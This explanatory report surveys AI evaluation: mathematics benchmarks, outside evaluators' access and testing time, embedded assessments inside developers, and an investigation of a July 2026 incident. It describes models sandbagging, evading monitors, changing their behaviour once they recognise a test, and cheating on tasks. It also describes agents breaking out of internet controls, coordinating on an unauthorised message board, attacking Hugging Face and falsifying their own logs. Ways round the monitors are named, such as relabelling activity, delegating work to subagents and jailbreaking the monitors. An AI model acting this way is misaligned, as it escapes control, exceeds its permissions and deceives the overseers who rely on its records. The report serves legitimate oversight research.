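Comparisons between systems are uncertain too, although all four faced the same problems. Apart from the problem that ProofCouncil lost to server errors, it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro differed on only two problems, and ProofCouncil solved both. If the systems were equally good, one of them would win both half the time. ProofCouncil's five-problem lead over Momus is better evidence, but two equally good systems would still produce a split that one-sided about one time in 16.

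The organisers would need roughly 90 problems, or nine batches, to estimate a success rate near 60% to within ten percentage points. The second and third batches each needed about 30 referees. A company can run far more problems if it does not wait for people to check the answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that OpenAI released 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, but that about half were unverified at release.

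The third batch, in October 2026, shows how much scores can change in four months. The organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and tested five systems on ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports all five scores. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. MerLean, another harness, solved four, and Siege, a harness supplied by Anthropic, solved three. Humanize solved none and runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Together, the five systems solved all ten problems.

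OpenAI's score rose from five to seven. If its true success rate had been 60% both times, it would still have gained two or more problems by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer models are much better, as their results on open problems show, but two batches of ten problems are too small a sample to measure by how much. The fall in cost is clearer. GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $36, less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost in June, according to First Proof (2026). Citations improved more slowly, and referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

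The organisers also changed the scoring to penalise wrong answers. This gives developers a reason to let a system leave a problem unanswered instead of submitting another false proof for referees to check. Siege did leave some problems unanswered.

The Kimi-based system cost about $2,000 in total to run, and every answer it gave contained major errors. The reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro had been in December 2025. Researchers who study open-weight models because they can't get access to closed ones may be studying models well behind the frontier, at least in mathematics. But the batch included only one system built on an open-weight model, so the poor results may be partly due to the harness.

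Each set of problems works as a clean test only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems in the second batch, but by then both the problems and the human solutions were online. An AI model had checked nine of the proofs, and the tenth was only a partial answer that passed under the study's own criterion, so the result is not comparable with the six passes that referees gave ProofCouncil.

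### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

Epoch AI built a larger test, FrontierMath, by asking only for answers that a computer can mark. Most of its several hundred problems are private, and each answer is a number or a symbolic expression. A contributor writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that answers in Tier 4, the hardest set, had to be exact numbers of at least about 20 digits. A model therefore has practically no chance of guessing them. The best models scored about 2% when FrontierMath began in late 2024.

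The format makes it easier to test systems on many problems without referees. Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems into a system called AI co-mathematician and collected the answers itself, without showing the problems to the developers. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48% (*AI co-mathematician* (2026)). The 95% interval is about 33% to 63%, half the width of the interval for ProofCouncil's six out of ten. However, the developers set no limit on computing, so the score is not directly comparable with those of systems that had a limit.

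Automatic grading of the final answer alone cannot show whether the reasoning was sound. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the right conclusion on the fifth problem through an argument with a serious error, and all three referees rejected it. If only the choice between "prove" and "disprove" had been graded, the response would have received full marks. FrontierMath uses long numbers as answers, which makes such lucky successes unlikely but excludes the many research questions whose answer is a proof.

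OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became controversial when the company reported a high score for its o3 model. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that OpenAI had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI had held back only 50 problems for independent testing. The First Proof mathematicians described OpenAI's access more cautiously, as covering "a subset". Epoch AI and OpenAI said they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

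Outsiders cannot inspect a verbal agreement. Even a company that keeps such a promise could use the problems to choose between checkpoints or adjust a harness, raising its score without training on them. The withheld problems offer a partial check, because a model that benefited from seeing the others should do worse on the 50 it has not seen. But if a model scored around 25% on 250 familiar problems, a drop of up to about 13 percentage points on the 50 new ones could easily be chance, so this check would miss a moderate advantage.

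First Proof also received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI for its second and third batches, along with foundation grants. Google.org and the US defence research agency DARPA supported the third batch as well. Gilbert, who contributed a problem to the second batch, compared this to drug companies sponsoring research or even designing the trials. The organisers tried to limit the donors' influence by paying referees but not themselves, and by publishing their expenses. OpenAI did not have a copy of the answers. These arrangements probably matter more than whether a company contributed money.

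Epoch AI has since worked with Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester on a test that doesn't rely on secret answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) consists of 68 problems of Paul Erdős that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. All were still open in August 2026, so no training data could contain their solutions. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which lets a computer check the whole argument, and every system has the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

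The same model solved seven out of ten problems in First Proof. Both scores can be right, because mathematicians had already found short proofs for First Proof's problems, whereas Bloom selected problems that nobody had solved. Using solved problems also avoids AGMAI's objection to testing closed models on open problems.

### When the answer key is wrong

In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations. The agents had the kinds of tools a physicist would have, and a computer compared their final answers with the human ones. Unlike First Proof, *TheoPhysEval* did not discard problems because an agent could solve them. Its score is therefore a better guide to what a physicist would find in ordinary use, though only for well-defined calculations that would typically take an expert about a day or less.

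GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The computer had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but the researchers checked them and found that the model was right and the human solutions contained mistakes. Each uncorrected mistake would have lowered the score by two percentage points.

Errors in the answer key matter little when a model gets most questions wrong, but they may account for most of its apparent failures once it gets nearly all of them right. A better model could then score no higher than a worse one. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the same problem more widely. Experts who re-graded the answers found broken evaluations and leading benchmarks that were nearly saturated, meaning models had almost reached the top score.

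Evaluators can catch errors in an answer key by having an expert examine every case where the model disagrees with it, as long as the model is right often enough to keep such cases few. They will still miss any mistake that the model and the key share. First Proof reduced the risk of errors in advance by having a second mathematician referee each human proof.

### Research without a single right answer

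Most research does not begin with a precise question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies that tested AI agents on some of the vaguer work that comes before one. Kirgis and colleagues took the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own versions of the papers, which the researchers behind the originals rejected.

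The original authors are well placed to judge, since they know which experiments are informative and which tempting ideas fail. They may also prefer the approach they took. First Proof's referees had less reason to favour a particular approach, because they did not know who had written an answer and most had not set the problem. But a mathematician can recognise a correct proof even if it takes an unfamiliar route. Judging whether an unfamiliar research project was worth doing is harder, and two good reviewers may disagree.

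The study covers only two cases, too few to give a useful success rate. Agents that produced an acceptable paper 80% of the time would still fail twice in a row one time in 25. The study is mainly valuable for its record of how the agents failed. Kirgis and colleagues read everything the agents had done, found that the agents sometimes violated their instructions, and released the logs and reviews. They also asked twelve coauthors to predict the results before the experiments began, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious.

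## What do outside evaluators see before a release, and for how long?

First Proof tests models that anyone can use, but safety evaluators often work on unreleased models, so the developer decides which version they test, what information they get about it and when they have to finish.

### An evaluation from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers. One excerpt requires testers to keep even the terms of the agreement secret. Another ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

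OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its harness for coding agents, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. It told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

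METR's tests focused on what the model could do rather than how it was inclined to behave, because METR thinks limited ability is still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control.

Evaluators also have to check whether they can trust their results. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

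METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day of the limited launch, after OpenAI had reviewed a draft. METR is free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that has since become public.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can be generous with one of these and strict with another. The paper combines them into three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

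| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read answers and chains of thought, compare checkpoints, use a helpful-only version, turn safety filters on and off | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of the safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
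| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on their own data, see how likely it was to choose each word, see how the safety filters respond | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings of the released product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and alter the model's internal activity, set their own goal for further training, inspect the safety filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

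With AL1, evaluators can ask for dangerous help and search for jailbreaks. Without a helpful-only version, refusals can interfere with their tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 after its release because Anthropic's filters led to refusals or sent some of their prompts to a weaker model.

Prompting alone is a poor way to find rare behaviour because evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. They may never try the phrase that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model.

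AL2 adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or piece of a word. If a model that answers immediately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying "yes" to a question, an evaluator with log-probabilities can measure that rate in one query, instead of the thousands needed with AL1. Log-probabilities help less with long tasks, where the same misbehaviour could take many forms. Fine-tuning, which here means further training on the evaluators' own data, can bring out a dangerous ability that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

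At AL3, evaluators can study activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Activations may show that a model is deliberately underperforming even when its text doesn't. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on closed models. The evidence for its value came mostly from models that anyone can download.

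Information helps evaluators interpret what they find. A developer that reports only results with its safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. At AL1, the developer might only confirm that its own test results agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. Evaluators with AL3 could check this by reading the transcripts. But they could make little use of a large set of transcripts if they had only three days to read it, and even complete training data would not make a backdoor easy to find by prompting.

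Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. METR described only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other evaluators may have received more access, since Charnock and colleagues could base their levels only on public information.

The labels are not yet standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2. A developer that says it granted "AL1" would still have to list what that included.

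### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. A deceptive model could then behave well until its release.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 to examine how reasoning about being in a test affects its rate of covert actions. Removing such reasoning raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought but not edit it could not run this experiment.

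A model may also detect that it is being tested without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

These results are good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, but they do not show how much a typical black-box test underestimates the danger. Altering a model's internal activity can also change its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so evaluators would need to compare the effects of different alterations. Apollo has a business interest in deeper access, although part of its evidence comes from the developers' own system cards.

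OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) strengthens Apollo's case. It reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could sandbag without being caught. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a way to make its model treat a test as real, Apollo thinks outsiders should be able to use it too. More generally, it thinks outsiders should get every kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. This rule would cover new methods without being rewritten, but a company whose internal tests use little access would have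 to give outsiders very little.

### How long evaluators get

The blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published testing times up to April 2026 for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked the results. Most of these figures come from system cards and evaluators' reports.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
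| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
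| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

None of these periods reaches the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The closest was for GPT-5, where METR received its first checkpoint exactly four weeks before the release, although its testing took three weeks. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

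Following one evaluator's work with one developer makes it easier to tell whether testing times are shrinking. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days to three weeks, then fell to two weeks. The AI Security Institute had about a week with two of Anthropic's models in late 2025 and three working days with the next one in the table. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September 2026 the institute got no time with Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had METR test the new one.

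In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some evaluators said they now get days to test a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

Some evaluators have therefore probably had less time for testing in 2026, but the figures do not establish a trend across the industry. Developers do not always publish how long an evaluation lasted, and SecureBio's eight days of biology tests are not comparable with METR's three weeks of software tasks.

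If evaluators start as early as a month before launch, the developer may change the model so much that their results no longer apply to the released version. In a related case, the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 but, according to Transformer, could not properly test the final safeguards. Evaluators could avoid this by starting on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final version.

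### What a short test misses

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of missing the behaviour in *n* runs is 0.999ⁿ. An evaluator who does 100 runs each business day would miss it about 74% of the time after 3 business days (300 runs), 14% after 20 (2,000 runs) and 5% after 30 (3,000 runs).

A clean result from 300 runs is therefore weak reassurance. Even a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the 300. If people used the model a million times, they would encounter that behaviour around 10,000 times.

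Serious incidents can be much rarer than this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of other organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. At that rate, about one in 47,000 runs, an evaluator would have a 94% chance of seeing no incidents in 3,000 runs, and would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But these incidents happened because a misconfigured test environment had live internet access, so the rate could be very different in another setting.

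The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If it recognises the test and misbehaves only a tenth as often, an evaluator will miss the behaviour 74% of the time even in 3,000 runs, which cancels the benefit of the extra 2,700 runs. This is one reason to want deeper access as well as more time.

### How to tell whether a result is valid

More runs do not help if the test's design keeps the model from performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests in which the AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score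 as a lower bound when performance is still rising with the budget.

The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. To find out the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the tools and budget of a capable user. To compare models, the evaluator should give each one the same tasks, scoring and budget. To test safeguards, the evaluator must imitate the strongest plausible attacker. After the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, it used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak throughout long tasks. A tester who typed single prompts could have badly underestimated the damage an attacker might do.

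OpenAI also wants every report to explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty test questions and sandbagging. These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR removed the successes that came from cheating.

Other checks don't change the score but make it less reassuring. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition.

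Much of this advice would make the tests harder to pass, even though OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products. Following the advice takes time, but OpenAI does not propose a minimum testing period. It also does not try to settle how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, the area where Apollo most wants white-box access.

### Leaks, staff time and delay

Developers object to wider access mainly because their secrets could leak. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords or keys, and access that continues after it should have ended. Ordinary testing could lead to some of these. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a safety filter would help an attacker.

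Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine sensitive systems. An API can provide much of the deeper access while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each person's access to what their task requires, and record everything they do. It can also have them read the most sensitive documents on its premises. Hurel and colleagues match safeguards like these to particular risks and specify whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them. Google supported their project, and their risk ratings are based on the judgment of experts from developers, evaluators and elsewhere, not on measured rates of leaks.

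These safeguards protect a model better than they protect a company's ideas. A developer can close an evaluator's account, but an evaluator who works for several companies will remember what they learned at each. Non-disclosure agreements address this only partly, and they can keep relevant findings from the public. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings says that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about disclosing information could offer deeper access to the model instead.

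They also infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often agree to assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because a company's willingness to grant a week of black-box access does not show that it would find a month of white-box access worthwhile.

Outside evaluation takes staff time, since someone has to set up the accounts, supervise the testing and answer questions. Standard terms would shorten the negotiations, and a single member of staff could coordinate each evaluation. Delay is harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest compensating for a short evaluation period with deeper access or fuller information, but this is only a partial remedy. For example, log-probabilities let evaluators reach a statistically reliable result with fewer runs. If a developer gives evaluators neither more time nor this extra access or information,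 the evaluation will be less reliable.

Testing can also do harm directly. Ticong reports that models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent posed as several different people to get a maintainer of real open-source software to accept harmful code, which a human rejected. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. Anthropic's three other incidents involved an environment that was misconfigured because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. However, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so excluding outsiders would not remove this danger, and both developers and evaluators need better containment.

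### Dangers that arise before the final version

Even full access to a finished model would come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that corrupts its successor while the company is still using it internally. Risk also depends heavily on whether the company monitors all its internal use and how it responds when something goes wrong, which evaluators cannot learn by prompting a model.

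METR had a similar concern after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, which METR found somewhat reassuring. If a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or it may have learned to evade the monitoring, and METR says evaluators cannot tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. METR has begun to get such access at Anthropic, which announced this in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

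## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with on-site inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. It argues that evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who try to make models follow human intentions. A company that refuses a request should give the evaluators its reason.

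Embedded evaluators could test live systems, such as the software that monitors AI agents and the sandboxes that contain them. They could read agents' logs and incident reports, interview the staff who build the safeguards, and sit in on meetings. If an engineer told them that the company monitors every agent, they could check that claim against the logs.

### What a finished model cannot show

Some dangers come from the systems around a model. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An agent could change one setting to give its activity a different label, which made monitoring much less likely. Evaluators could not have found this flaw by sending prompts to the finished model.

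A company can also overlook gaps in its own monitoring. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype "not intended for release", so a pre-release evaluation would not have included it.

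Other problems arise during training and may be hard to see afterwards. As OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, how often the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators who see only the final checkpoint cannot trace such a change to the training that caused it. Because of a technical error, Anthropic based rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to make its reasoning look good, which would make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour.

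### The first assessment, at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and answered his questions.

Besides the labelling flaw, Rein found that the monitors missed all the work agents delegated to subagents. Basic jailbreaks also worked reliably against the monitors, even when he warned them about the attack. Anthropic has fixed some of these problems. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

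The assessment was narrow. METR's account, which omits some sensitive information, mentions no test of whether alerts reached a human reviewer in time to prevent harm. METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with one person from each organisation. METR announced in October that they had again found new vulnerabilities.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In the July incident, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the models' behavior.

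METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of one such investigation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records came from its last week. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

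The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

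METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. Future evaluators will therefore have to check whether the logs they receive are accurate.

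OpenAI did not let the investigators query the main model, and said its own researchers could no longer use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the planned fixes, and similar behaviour during training since May. The report can therefore explain much of what the agents did in one week, but not how they came to behave that way or whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

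OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR stated that the report noted any other removals that were important to the conclusions.

The investigators were also short of time. Three people had six days, so each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR expects that some of their errors remain undetected.

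### The pledges and the open letter

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company whether or not its rivals did the same. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings, and say what access they had been refused, without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed support within hours, and Altman committed OpenAI to employee-like access. Ough noted that such promises do not always last, citing the "Superalignment" safety unit that OpenAI created in 2023 and dissolved within a year.

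Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It welcomed statements from the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and set five conditions for credible assessments. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who run evaluation organisations and could gain work from the idea.

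To stay independent, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Otherwise an evaluator might soften a report to protect its income.

Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise, because a single team could miss a danger outside its field. They should also let these organisations say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff, since a jointly agreed report could leave out a serious objection.

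Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company could remove information only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. These rules are meant to stop a company from advertising an assessment while hiding its results. By contrast, OpenAI had the right to remove almost any non-public information from METR's August report.

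Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits, and they need funding that will continue after an unflattering report. Without these, they may avoid looking for bad news. METR acknowledged another pressure in the Hugging Face investigation, one that secure funding would not remove. It worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

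Evaluators should be able to see what senior employees doing comparable work can see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. This prevents the company from choosing the evidence, since its selection can distort an investigation even when nobody intends it to. For example, METR significantly expanded and revised its Hugging Face report after OpenAI added to its first selection of transcripts.

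OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, do not fully meet these conditions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will use its own software to help monitor training and improve alignment, which sounds more like a supplier's job than an assessor's. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it took these terms from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

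### Why access is not enough

Evaluators who work inside a company may still learn little. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up this objection to embedding. Developers' own staff have full access, and their tests still miss problems. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, especially when several agents interact.

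Evaluators could answer the objection by publishing the results of tests that a company might fail. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the company proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims about whether a model tries to undermine its developer's control:

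- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests found no inclination towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

To judge a claim that a model never attempted a given behavior during internal use, readers need to know how much of the agents' activity the company's monitors cover and what share of attempts they catch in that part. If the monitors cover 90% of activity and catch 80% of the attempts within it, they catch 72% of all attempts (0.9 × 0.8), and a single attempt has a 28% chance of going unnoticed. A statement that evaluators had "full access to the monitoring system" doesn't give readers either figure.

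Evaluators could estimate the catch rate by staging their own attempts, but they would also have to publish how many they staged. If the monitors caught 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 44% to 97%. If they caught 800 out of 1,000, it would be about 77% to 82%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the kinds of attack the evaluators had thought of.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, because monitoring systems change quickly. Each report should give the scope, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the company has not yet followed. Evaluators should also say whether redactions affect the conclusions. To answer the objection about access, they would need to list what they requested but did not receive, and explain how they chose the records they read. They could withhold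 the details of a vulnerability until the company has fixed it, and still publish how often the monitors failed.

Even good evidence has little effect if the company ignores it. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee responsible for responding to the evaluators. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board, with a government body eventually involved if that failed. The company would publish its plan for following the recommendations.

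Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators work on site. Evaluators in the building may overhear commercial secrets, and a court could order them to hand over their findings, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing evaluators. On-site work does let a developer keep its data on its own computers rather than the evaluator's. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

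### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to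 outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

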